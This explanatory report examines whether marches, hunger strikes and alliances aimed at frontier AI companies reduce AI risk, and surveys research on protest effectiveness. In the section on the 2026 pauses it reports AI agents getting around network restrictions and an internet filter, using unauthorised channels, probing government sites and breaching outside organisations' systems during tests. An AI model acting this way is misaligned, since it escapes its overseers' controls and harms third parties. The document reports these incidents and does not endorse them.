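# Do protests at AI companies and alliances with existential-risk advocates reduce AI risk?

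## Who protests outside AI companies, and how is it supposed to reduce risk?

Since 2023, small groups of campaigners have marched, gone on hunger strike and sat down in doorways outside the offices of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Most of the campaigners want these companies to stop training more capable models, some for a while and some for good, because they think a sufficiently capable system could escape human control and kill everyone. Other people object to what the companies' AI already does to workers, children or the targets of surveillance, and they have had to decide whether to march alongside people who talk about extinction. People who agree about the dangers still disagree about whether such protests or alliances reduce them.

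### The pause letter and the groups that came after it

The demand for a pause is slightly older than the marches. In the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published in March, researchers and executives called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about a week before, for at least six months. They wanted a public pause that outsiders could verify and that included all the key actors. If the companies could not arrange one quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check. The letter also asked lawmakers for dedicated regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on synthetic material, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.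 The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the letter did not ask for a halt to all AI research or the withdrawal of products already on the market. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter, as did Elon Musk, and the institute counted 27,565 signatures by early May, but no pause followed.

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht that May. According to its *Theory of Change*, the group aims to halt frontier development worldwide "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control". It proposes an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, and it would allow developers to train general AI systems only where they can guarantee the systems' safety. It keeps its protests within the law. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with the same goal.

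Stop AI, which activists in the San Francisco Bay Area formed in 2024, goes further in both its demand and its methods. According to *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, it demands that the US government shut down OpenAI and any other company building artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do any intellectual task a human can), and permanently ban AGI development. Its members practise civil disobedience (open, nonviolent lawbreaking for a political end), usually by sitting in front of a company's doors until the police arrest them. In KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*, one member argued that OpenAI should never build a smarter-than-human system without proof that it would stay safe forever, and that OpenAI has no such proof.

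Stop the AI Race asks for much less. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher who fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025, leads its marches in San Francisco. Its single demand, quoted from its website in the Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), is that the head of every major lab publicly promise to pause frontier development if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same. No company would have to stop alone. The specific demand attracts people whom a general complaint about AI would not. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) writes that he would have stayed away from an "AI BAD" march. According to the group's account in the Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, existing systems would stay in use during a pause, Chinese developers would have to stop too, and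 researchers would move to narrower applications or safety work.

The newest campaign, from autumn 2026, opposes recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with people doing less and less of it. In March, according to Futurism, Trazzi had already told reporters at a march that AI able to automate AI research was the reason for wanting a pause at all. In September, Bengio called for a ban on the fully autonomous form, as reported in BOL News' *AI pioneer 'Yoshua Bengio' sparks alarm with call to ban AI self-improvement*. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, demonstrators stood outside its headquarters with signs reading "Ban RSI". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic two months earlier, wanted the company to lobby governments and coordinate with its rivals for a complete ban, according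 to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*.

It isn't clear what such a ban would cover. OpenAI and Anthropic both said publicly this autumn that AI speeds up parts of their research but that fully autonomous self-improvement has not happened. A ban on the fully autonomous form would therefore not forbid anything either company says it is doing. But Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* describes RSI as a training method that almost every frontier lab is probably already using. A ban on RSI in that looser sense would stop much current work, so campaigners who all call for a ban may want quite different laws.

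### Existential-risk advocates and present-harms critics

Existential-risk advocates, whom opponents often call "doomers", campaign mainly because advanced AI might kill or permanently disempower humanity. Andrea Miotti makes this case in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. He fears superintelligence, by which he means swarms of fully autonomous AI systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. His nonprofit, ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit it everywhere and leave other AI development alone. Advocates disagree on the remedy. Miotti thinks that merely slowing the race would do nothing about the risk of extinction, whereas PauseAI would accept a halt that ends once the safety problem is solved.

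Present-harms critics campaign mainly against harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, job loss or injury to children. One such group, Britain's Pull the Plug, wants to end the harms of current products and put those products under democratic oversight. In a PauseAI press release (2026), its spokesperson complained that politicians are giving AI the power to change people's lives and hurt children, and that the public "didn't get any say in it". Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, a report on a London march in February 2026, describes further concerns among the crowd about data centres, their water use, and what reliance on chatbots might do to people's minds. One musician there wanted a licensing scheme that would authorise only legitimate uses.

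These labels describe what somebody campaigns on most, and plenty of people worry about both. At the San Francisco march of July 2026, demonstrators complained of rents, layoffs and environmental damage as well as extinction. But the difference affects which demands help each camp. A pause on training leaves today's chatbots, hiring software and cameras running, so on its own it does little for a present-harms critic except prevent any harm the next models would have caused. Both camps could benefit from regulators with real powers and from liability for harm, both of which the signatories of the 2023 letter requested.

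### Four routes from a march to a safer world

PauseAI has explained its reasoning more fully than the other groups. Its organisers start from the claim that most AI researchers and most of the public are already worried. They think the obstacles to action are the race between companies and between countries, a lack of urgency, and people's difficulty in grasping how bad things could get.

If that is right, the route through public opinion depends mostly on salience, which is how important people think an issue is compared with others, rather than which side they take. A voter who would like slower AI but votes on the cost of housing puts no pressure on anybody to slow it. Protest is supposed to help by drawing journalists, and PauseAI argues that even small protests get very good coverage because the subject is new, though that advantage presumably wears off. Marches also recruit members.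 PauseAI's British branch puts more weight on recruitment, writing in *One year of PauseAI UK* that it does not see persuading more of the public as its comparative advantage "at the moment", since other organisations already do that and progress in AI will itself frighten people. The branch can be there when those people look for something to join. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* makes the related argument that a movement has to exist before a political opportunity arrives, because there will be no time to build one afterwards. That may well be true, but it makes the strategy hard to test, because the theory is consistent with marches that have no visible result.

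A second way protests are meant to reduce risk is by influencing lawmakers. The organisers of PauseAI want an international treaty, like those on blinding laser weapons and on the CFCs that damage the ozone layer. A few countries would begin, probably at a summit, and others would follow. The organisers also think a government with leverage over Nvidia, TSMC or ASML could stop the industry more quickly by halting work at that one company. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips that developers use for training, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on ASML's machines. Most of the work of influencing lawmakers is lobbying, but marches can encourage the public to take part. Aleesa Carbo, an AI researcher who joined the July march, told the San Francisco Chronicle that demonstrations may not be enough alone but can get people to contact their representatives. Some protesters also appeal to local government.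 *Michael Trazzi's quick takes* announced a march to ask San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause within the city.

The leaders of the companies are a more direct target. Each can say, with some justification, that stopping alone would only let a rival take the lead. The conditional pause answers this excuse, since a company risks very little by promising to stop only when everyone else does. *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices* (Thubron, 2025) reports Trazzi's hope that enough public statements of this kind would add up to global coordination. But the demand requires the other labs to stop "credibly", and until somebody can check that they have, in China as well as California, the promise never takes effect. Protesters can also try to make carrying on more damaging for a company, without persuading anyone. Elliot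 Callender, who began a hunger strike outside Anthropic in November 2026, said that it would be "bad press" for the company if he had to go past forty days.

Finally, protests can target employees, who could resign, speak out or argue for restraint from inside. In May 2024 protesters in San Francisco held signs telling OpenAI's staff to quit and trust their consciences, and Trazzi has since invited staff to march. David Krueger, of the AI-risk nonprofit Evitable, doubts that this does much at Anthropic, where he thinks some workers have "really drunk the Kool-Aid". KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* and IBTimes UK together report that two former insiders, Coxon and former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, joined the November rally. Both had already left their jobs, so their presence is evidence that some insiders share the protesters' fear, but not that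 a protest caused it. Miotti credits Coxon's resignation with waking up lawmakers around the world, but even if he is right, the resignation could have had that effect without any march.

### What a claim of effectiveness has to show

Whichever route a campaigner has in mind, the claim that a protest reduces risk holds only if all of the following are true:

1. The protest changes somebody's mind, or raises somebody's costs.
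2. That change alters a decision, such as a vote in a legislature, a company's training plans or a researcher's choice of job.
3. The altered decision lowers the risk.
4. The gain is larger than any harm the protest does, and larger than what the same people could have achieved with the same effort elsewhere.

Protests should be judged by their counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. If a mayor meets the marchers and then announces a policy he had settled on the week before, the march had no effect on that policy. When the first AI protests took place, *Go Mobilize* (2023) noted that there was no significant research on whether such protests worked.

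It is easy to misjudge a chain like this in either direction. Suppose a march reduces risk only if seven things happen: journalists cover it, the coverage worries readers, the worry lasts until a bill comes up, lawmakers notice, they pass the bill, the law applies to the companies that matter, and those companies obey. If each step has an invented 70% chance, given that the earlier ones happened, the chance of all seven is 0.7 to the seventh power, or about 8%. Someone who checks the steps one at a time and finds each plausible will tend to overestimate the chance that they all happen.

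A march can be worth its cost even if it is unlikely to succeed. In a more pessimistic case, each of four steps has a one-in-ten chance, so the march succeeds one time in 10,000. If the march costs $20,000 and the resulting decision would prevent $1 billion of damage, the expected gain is $100,000, five times the cost. People who think the stakes include human extinction would put the damage far higher, so they would accept a much smaller chance of success.

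The same arithmetic applies to harm, though. If the march also has a one-in-20,000 chance of putting lawmakers off a decision they would otherwise have made, the expected loss is $50,000 and the march comes out $30,000 ahead. If that chance is one in 10,000, the march comes out $20,000 behind. Even in the first case, the march was the wrong choice if spending the same money on meetings with lawmakers would have produced a net gain of $60,000. Nobody can measure the difference between those two chances for a single march. High stakes are therefore a reason to take protest seriously, but showing that it helps requires evidence about whether protests usually win lawmakers over or put them off.

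### Whether to protest, and with whom

Protesting and choosing allies are separate decisions. Stop AI has held its own sit-ins. In October 2025 Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, signed the same open letter against superintelligence, an alliance that didn't require a protest. The London march of February 2026 combined protest and alliance. PauseAI UK organised it with Pull the Plug and Assemble, a group that promotes citizens' assemblies, and according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug turned out in equal numbers.

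An alliance has to meet the same four conditions as a protest, but it has different drawbacks. A partner can drive away a group's existing supporters, or weaken the group's demand until it no longer addresses the risk the group cares about. The gains may also be uneven. A joint campaign that wins a pause on training gives existential-risk advocates most of what they wanted, but critics of present harms still have every existing product to deal with.

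## What have marches and hunger strikes at AI companies achieved so far?

### The DeepMind campaign and the hunger strikes of 2025

PauseAI began as a server on the chat platform Discord. Most of its early volunteers had never organised anything, and in several countries one person started alone, handing out leaflets or writing to politicians. The demands at early rallies were sweeping. In May 2024, for instance, protesters asked OpenAI's staff to resign, a demand the company itself could not grant.

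PauseAI's 2025 campaign against Google DeepMind was narrower because it concerned a promise the company had already made. According to Al Jazeera's *مظاهرات ضد غوغل بسبب الذكاء الاصطناعي*, which draws on a Business Insider report, Google promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to let neutral outsiders test its models and to disclose what role they and governments played. PauseAI accused it of ignoring that promise and staged a mock trial, with a judge and jury, outside DeepMind's London headquarters. The British branch also sent an open letter to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. PauseAI says that 60 policymakers signed the letter and that *Time* covered it at length.

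In response to the mock trial, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told reporters that the company was committed to developing AI safely and kept updating how it tests and reports on its models. In the reply Al Jazeera reported, the spokesperson neither admitted nor denied that the company had broken the Seoul promise. This is a small result, but the protest did get the company to defend its conduct in public.

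The hunger strikers who came next achieved less. On 1 September 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*, he wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI and to spend its resources on halting the global race through negotiation. He also wanted Dario Amodei, its chief executive, to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. Reichstadter gave a security guard a letter for Amodei and said he would fast until Amodei agreed to meet him.

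Trazzi began a fast outside DeepMind in London a few days later, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi asked only for a conditional pause. He fainted within about a week and ended his fast on the advice of two doctors, while Sheremet continued for a time. Reichstadter fasted for 30 days. Neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded, according to Morgan's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026).

### The marches of 2026

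In late February 2026, PauseAI UK and its partners marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. According to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, the marchers wanted the heads of the leading developers to publicly support a pause.

On 21 March, Stop the AI Race marched through San Francisco from Anthropic to OpenAI and then Elon Musk's xAI to demand a conditional pause. Futurism reports that former tech workers and researchers took part, along with members of PauseAI and of QuitGPT, which campaigns for a boycott of ChatGPT. Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in US history. That may well be true, though the London march three weeks earlier was larger.

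The group marched again on Saturday 11 July, from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the same demand. Hunter (2026) photographed the crowd for the local news site Mission Local in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*. Police closed streets for the marchers and there were no confrontations, according to *San Francisco*, a report by Rote Fahne News, a German outlet with ties to a political party. Financial Express found that the companies had not directly answered the demand.

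On 17 September, protesters marched from OpenAI to Anthropic, whose office was next to Dreamforce, a software conference where Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were speaking. The march ended at City Hall, where the protesters asked the mayor and supervisors to declare an AI emergency. They also called for a global treaty limiting advanced AI and urged employees of both companies to quit, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*.

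A different organisation, Irreplaceable, held the next protest, a set of "Freeze AI Now" walkouts on 20 October in 50 American cities and college campuses, one of them outside OpenAI. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions had launched Irreplaceable in August. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) describes the aim as a freeze on AI development during which the public and Congress could set rules. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists Stop the AI Race as a partner, but most of the partners are labour, climate and civic groups such as National Nurses United and the Sunrise Movement.

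In March, Stop the AI Race was asking the heads of AI companies for a promise. By 14 November, when it rallied outside OpenAI and in about twenty other cities, its main demand was that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were due to meet the following week, negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*, an AFP article in La Nación, quotes Clémence Peyrot, director of PauseAI's French branch, as saying that companies cannot be trusted to guarantee people's safety. Eight months without a direct answer could explain the turn to governments, although PauseAI had wanted a treaty all along.

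Anthropic's share listing drew protests to its headquarters on two days in one week. On Tuesday 17 November, members of Stop AI sang outside, and the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to KALW's *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week* (2026). On Thursday the 19th, the day trading began, campaigners held a lawful rally for a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI). Stop AI separately blocked the entrance later that day. A smaller group protested at the Nasdaq exchange in New York, where police detained several people, according to UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*, which cites a Guardian report. IBTimes UK notes that Anthropic's prospectus had already acknowledged that letting AI systems design their successors without supervision would be unsafe. Investors had the prospectus before the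 rally, so the rally cannot have prompted that admission.

Four days after the listing, on 23 November, Elliot Callender began his hunger strike on the same pavement. He wants Anthropic to stop recursive self-improvement and all AI training, and to spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Davis's *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* reports that he also wants every Anthropic product to carry a notice titled "AI might kill everyone". A second person joined him the next day, and several others sat with him at a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving. Anthropic did not immediately respond to Davis. Callender was still fasting on 2 December, his tenth day, when Pho (2026) reported on the strike in *Is the AI safety movement ready for drastic measures?* PauseAI UK also marched through London again in late November, calling for a pause and tighter regulation.

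### How many people came

Different people counted the crowds in different ways, and organisers have a motive to count high.

| Date | Place | Number present, and who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | London | A few dozen (Transformer) |
| Late February 2026 | London | About 300 at the peak (Transformer); 500 over the whole day (Pull the Plug, a co-organiser) |
| 21 March 2026 | San Francisco | Nearly 200 (Trazzi, the organiser) |
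| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Over 200 (San Francisco Chronicle, via Hindustan Times); about 350 (Rote Fahne News); about 400 (Financial Express); "hundreds" (Hunter, on the spot) |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | Dozens (Africanews) |
| 20 October 2026 | San Francisco | About two dozen (KQED) |
| 14 November 2026 | San Francisco | About 150 (AFP, via La Nación) |
| 14 November 2026 | Paris | About 100 (Peyrot, an organiser) |
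| 19 November 2026 | San Francisco | About three dozen by 11:00 (The Guardian, via UA.News); more than 100 (IBTimes UK) |
| Late November 2026 | London | Hundreds (Anadolu, via Yeni Şafak) |

The highest count for 11 July is about twice the lowest, so the crowd may have barely grown since March or as much as doubled. The two figures for 19 November may both be right, since more people could have arrived after 11 a.m.

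Even allowing for errors that large, turnout at the San Francisco marches shows no sign of steady growth. The September march fell on a Thursday and the October walkout on a Tuesday, which may explain their low turnout. But the crowd on 14 November was also smaller than every estimate for July, even though it was a Saturday and followed a summer of alarming news about AI.

Turnout grew more in London, from a few dozen people to about 300. PauseAI's own growth was smaller, because Pull the Plug brought as many people to the February march as PauseAI UK did. PauseAI UK would have brought at most about 150 people, still several times the previous summer's turnout. The crowds in both cities are tiny compared with those at protests on other subjects, as Transformer notes of London.

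### Coverage, politicians and recruits

A protest can produce press coverage, contact with politicians, new members or a changed decision. Only a changed decision reduces risk directly, and the other three matter to the extent they lead to one. So far, campaigners have had much more success with those three than with changing decisions.

Press coverage is the easiest result to confirm, and it seems to depend little on how many people turn up. Reichstadter sat alone on a chair, yet Business Insider, The Verge and Futurism covered him and Trazzi. KQED sent a reporter and a photographer to a rally of two dozen people. PauseAI lists BBC and *MIT Technology Review* reports on the February march as results. It also says that newspapers including the Guardian and the Wall Street Journal have used pictures of its placards to illustrate articles about public worry over AI. Its organisers think these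 pictures teach readers to connect a general unease about AI with a pause. They may be right, but a list of newspapers is not evidence of what readers took away. The coverage isn't always friendly, either. Tom's Hardware explained Callender's demands at some length, but its writer was sceptical of the treaty he wants, because model training is hard to see from outside and governments may have little interest in controlling it.

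PauseAI has reached politicians mainly through letters, briefings and conferences. In February 2026 it held a conference at the European Parliament with Ondřej Kolář, a Czech member, and by its count eight members attended. Its German chapter says it has briefed over 40 members of the Bundestag. PauseAI also says the Brussels conference led Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI Act through parliament, to suggest extending the Act's code of practice towards conditional limits on development above certain capability thresholds. Outsiders could check the attendance and ask Benifei what he proposed, but it is harder to establish that the conference prompted his suggestion, which would still have to be adopted before it became a rule.

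PauseAI's best argument for marching comes from the same conference. Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member of the parliament, agreed with the organisers but told them she needed more public support. If many politicians are in her position, visible crowds could get them to vote for what they already support in private. But she may have been politely declining, and it's hard to tell from one conversation, especially when the people reporting it are raising money to build a movement.

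The recruitment figures come from PauseAI itself. In mid-2026, after its largest march ever, held in London in February, it was receiving about 200 volunteer applications a month, or roughly 50 a week. According to *Pull the plug*, a newspaper report copied on the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva, sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They reached 681 in the week that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

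One employee's resignation brought in about fourteen times the usual number of recruits. PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that same week, and some of the 681 recruits may have come through those, but none of its earlier marches had drawn a similar number. Formosa Deportiva also describes Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who joined Pull the Plug after a summer of reading about the Hugging Face attack and Coxon. Most recruits seem to have joined because of the news. PauseAI could fairly reply that its small rallies had kept an organisation going for alarmed people to join. The November turnouts suggest that few of the new recruits in San Francisco had yet joined a march.

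### Did any company change a decision because of protests?

In 2026, the companies did several things that resemble what the protesters wanted. Each came after a protest, but that alone proves little because there is a protest every couple of months. It also helps to consider what else was happening to the company, and how closely its actions matched the protesters' specific demands. A company that was giving in to protesters would probably do something close to what they had asked for.

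#### Hassabis's answer on a collective pause

The best candidate on that second comparison is an answer Hassabis gave in January 2026. A Bloomberg journalist asked him about the idea of a collective pause, and he said, "I think so." Financial Express reports the exchange from the website of Stop the AI Race, which presents it as a response to the call for a pause. Trazzi had asked for almost exactly this outside Hassabis's office four months earlier, and the summer's security incidents can't explain the answer because they happened later.

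Publicity about the hunger strike could plausibly have spread the question among journalists, one of whom then asked it, but nobody has shown that this happened. The journalist could easily have thought of the question without the strike, because in 2023 the Future of Life Institute had proposed a pause by all key actors. Agreeing with a hypothetical also doesn't commit a company to anything. Stop the AI Race evidently did not think the matter was closed, since it marched on DeepMind's office in July to ask for a public commitment. The strike may have helped get a chief executive to say something useful to campaigners, but it did not get him to change DeepMind's training plans.

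#### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

The pauses of summer and autumn 2026 were real decisions, and their timing at first suggests that the marches may have influenced them. Protesters marched on 11 July, and on 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training. They marched again on 17 September, and by 25 September OpenAI had announced a broader pause.

In both cases, though, there was a security failure between the march and the pause. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, starting on the day of the march. According to Yeni Şafak, agents in an internal test got around network restrictions, communicated through unauthorised channels and compromised parts of both companies' systems. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It then paused the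 reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

The September pause followed the same pattern, with two press accounts attributing it to the behaviour of OpenAI's own systems. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access on 20 September, three days after the march, and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) instead connected the pause with earlier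 incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

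These measures look like fixes for a security problem. The marchers had asked each company to promise to stop if its rivals did, but each company paused regardless of what its rivals did, for a limited time, and stopped only the work it thought risky. No company stopped training after the 30-day fast in 2025 or the marches of February and March 2026, when there had been no incident. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have paused without the protests.

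Protesters can still make the weaker claim that they influenced how long a company stopped or whether it told the public. A company might consider how such decisions will look, and two years of protests about losing control of AI could make a quick restart look worse. An employees' letter in July could have had the same effect from inside. Only people who were in the meetings where the company made these decisions could say whether the protests or the letter came up.

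#### Amodei's essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate on how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. The second proposal is close to what Trazzi had been demanding for a year. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and Musk posted "Dario is right" (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, 2026). Within a few days, the heads of all three companies on the route of the protest in March had endorsed some form of slowdown.

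The 2025 hunger strike and the marches in March and July came early enough to have influenced the essay, but the 17 September march came too late. The summer's incidents are an obvious alternative explanation, as is Coxon's resignation from Amodei's company only days before. Amodei also gave his own reason, that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He had been worried for years, too; the San Francisco Standard noted during the hunger strike that he had signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority.

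The timing slightly favours the protesters. Trazzi's marchers stood outside Anthropic's building in March, and by June the company had said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development. None of the summer's incidents had become public by then, so they can't account for the whole shift. But Anthropic's researchers were watching AI take over more of their own work that spring, and its chief executive already feared extinction, so the company didn't need marchers to explain why that might be dangerous.

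Anthropic then committed to taking only one of the three steps on its own: admitting outside evaluators. Altman pledged to match it. This may prove valuable, since a conditional pause needs someone to check it. But it was not the promise Stop the AI Race had asked for, and it did not require either company to stop training anything.

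## Does peaceful protest change opinions, votes and laws?

The effects of any protest are hard to separate from everything else going on at the time. Researchers have found a partial workaround for a few very large movements.

### Why protest and success go together anyway

Places with more protests often end up with more of what the protesters wanted. Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026) reports a 2018 finding by Muñoz and colleagues that US states with more climate protests had lower carbon dioxide emissions between 1990 and 2007, even after allowing for the ideology of each state's residents. The fund gives money to climate protesters, so it has an interest in the answer, but the bigger problem is that the protests may not have caused the lower emissions. States with many people who cared about the environment may have had more protests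 and, separately, cleaner power stations.

Statisticians can adjust for measured factors such as ideology or income, but not for a shift in local mood that no survey recorded. Such shifts also lead people to protest, so simple comparisons tend to overstate protests' effect by including changes that were already on the way. But if people protest most where they are losing, protests will look useless even when they help.

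### Using rain as a coin toss

Ideally, a researcher would choose at random which towns had a protest, then compare how the towns voted, but nobody has run that experiment. The nearest substitute is to compare towns where it rained on the day of a protest with towns where it didn't. People are less likely to go to a rally in the rain, and whether it rains on a particular day has nothing to do with local politics. So when a movement holds rallies across a whole country on the same date, some towns get smaller crowds by chance.

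Rainy regions differ from dry ones in other ways, so researchers use each place's usual rainfall at that time of year to compare places that had the same chance of rain on the day of the protest. They check that rain reduced attendance, then compare the places where it rained with those that stayed dry on an outcome such as votes at the next election. Dividing the difference in votes by the difference in attendance gives the effect of each additional protester. Economists call rain used this way an instrumental variable.

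As an invented example, suppose a movement holds rallies in 200 similar counties of 100,000 people each, and it rains in half of them. On average, 300 people turn up in the dry counties and 200 in the wet ones. At the next election, the party the movement favours averages 30,500 votes in the dry counties and 30,000 in the wet ones. Dry weather brought out 100 more protesters per county and the party got 500 more votes, so each additional protester added 5 votes. A researcher would also check the election before the rallies. If the party already got 500 more votes in the dry counties than in the wet ones, the rallies didn't cause the difference.

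A bigger crowd might win votes indirectly, by getting into the local paper or by inspiring someone to spend the next year knocking on doors. Five votes per protester therefore doesn't mean that each protester persuaded five neighbours.

The method has two weaknesses. First, if the rain lost the party 200 of those votes in some way unconnected with the rally, the rally accounts for only 300, and the effect falls from 5 votes per protester to 3. Second, the comparison misses anything that reaches wet and dry counties alike, such as national television coverage. The movement's total effect could be much larger than the local one, or smaller if the coverage annoyed people everywhere.

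### The Tea Party rallies of 2009

The best-known study of this kind, *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013), examines the Tea Party, a conservative-libertarian movement that opposed the Obama administration. On 15 April 2009, the US tax filing deadline, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended Tea Party rallies in 542 counties. The study compares 588 counties where it rained that day with 2,170 where it didn't. Rain cut attendance roughly in half, a drop equal to 0.082% of the population.

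The effect on votes was large. *Do Protests Work?* (2025), by Michael Dickens, an independent writer on charitable giving, reproduces the figures. Rain on the day of the rallies reduced the Republican vote in the 2010 midterm elections by the equivalent of 1.04% of the population (standard error 0.30). The published estimate is 12.6 votes per protester (standard error 4.2). The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, so anything from about 4 to 21 votes is plausible.

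Few of these votes seem to have come from people who switched sides. Rain reduced the Republican vote but did not increase the Democratic one, which suggests to Dickens that the rallies got sympathetic people to vote rather than changing anyone's mind. In a survey taken just before the election, however, strong support for the Tea Party was 5.7 percentage points higher (standard error 2.5) in districts that had stayed dry. Both can be true if the rallies mostly made conservatives more enthusiastic.

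Madestam and colleagues think one afternoon's weather still mattered eighteen months later because rallies build organisations. Counties with dry rallies had about 13% more local organisers the following year, and their residents gave more money to a Tea Party fund. Turnout in those counties was also roughly twice as high when the movement held rallies again in April 2010. Local newspapers each printed about one more article on the Tea Party in the week of a dry rally. But Madestam and colleagues put more weight on personal contact than on press coverage, because the effects were local and did not fade as voters and politicians learned more about the movement. Many founders of local groups had first met at a rally.

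The study also contains some of the best evidence about lawmakers. Members of Congress whose districts had dry weather for their rallies went on to vote more conservatively, by 1.9 points on a 100-point scale (standard error 0.9), and Democratic members were more likely to retire. Dickens says that none of the studies he relies on tested effects on policy, but his table includes the voting result. That result is barely statistically significant, and a member's more conservative votes may not change whether any bill passes.

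### Earth Day, the Women's March and Black Lives Matter

About 20 million Americans, a tenth of the population, took part in the first Earth Day on 22 April 1970. Notre Dame Magazine lists teach-ins and river clean-ups alongside the marches, so much of it was not protest in the usual sense. *Every Day Is Earth Day* (Hungerman and Moorthy, 2023) found that people in places with bad weather that day were less supportive of environmental protection 10 to 20 years later. By Dickens's figures, the gap was 0.9 percentage points overall (standard error 0.5), which could easily be chance, and 1.7 points (0.6) among people who were young in 1970.

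Places where it had rained on Earth Day also had more birth defects in the 1980s, presumably because weaker support for environmental rules left more pollution. Hungerman said on the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast* that the size of this effect surprised him. Such a surprising result calls for some caution, because the evidence for the steps between rain and birth defects is much weaker. Of the five pollutants measured, only carbon monoxide clearly differed between wet and dry places, and two were slightly lower in the wet places, where the explanation implies more pollution.

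Rain did not keep people away from the Women's March of 2017, so Larreboure and González could not use the usual method of estimating a protest's effect from rainfall. They instead used a statistical procedure to choose a combination of weather measures that did predict attendance. They found that bigger marches led to more votes for female candidates in the 2018 elections. Dickens sees no obvious flaw in this method but is wary of it because the added complexity makes mistakes harder to find.

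It is unclear whether the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests changed votes. Klein Teeselink and Melios compared counties with different amounts of rain during the protests, and estimated that each additional 1% of a county's population who protested raised the Democratic vote share there by 3.3 points (standard error 0.6). They then repeated the comparison using rain from nine other periods. If rain affected votes only through the protests, rain at other times should not have predicted the election result, but it did in six of the nine periods. Rain in the fortnight beginning 29 April, a month before most of the protests, had nearly as large an apparent effect as rain during them. They point out that places with a wet April may also have a wet June, but something else about rainy places that year could equally explain the result. Dickens leaves the study out of his main calculation.

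### The civil rights movement

In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the 1960s. He matched counties within 100 miles of a recent nonviolent protest to similar counties further away, and compared their votes in the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. Being near a nonviolent protest raised the Democratic vote share by about 1.6 points. He used rainfall only to study the violent protests that followed Martin Luther King's assassination, which appear to have moved white voters away from the Democrats.

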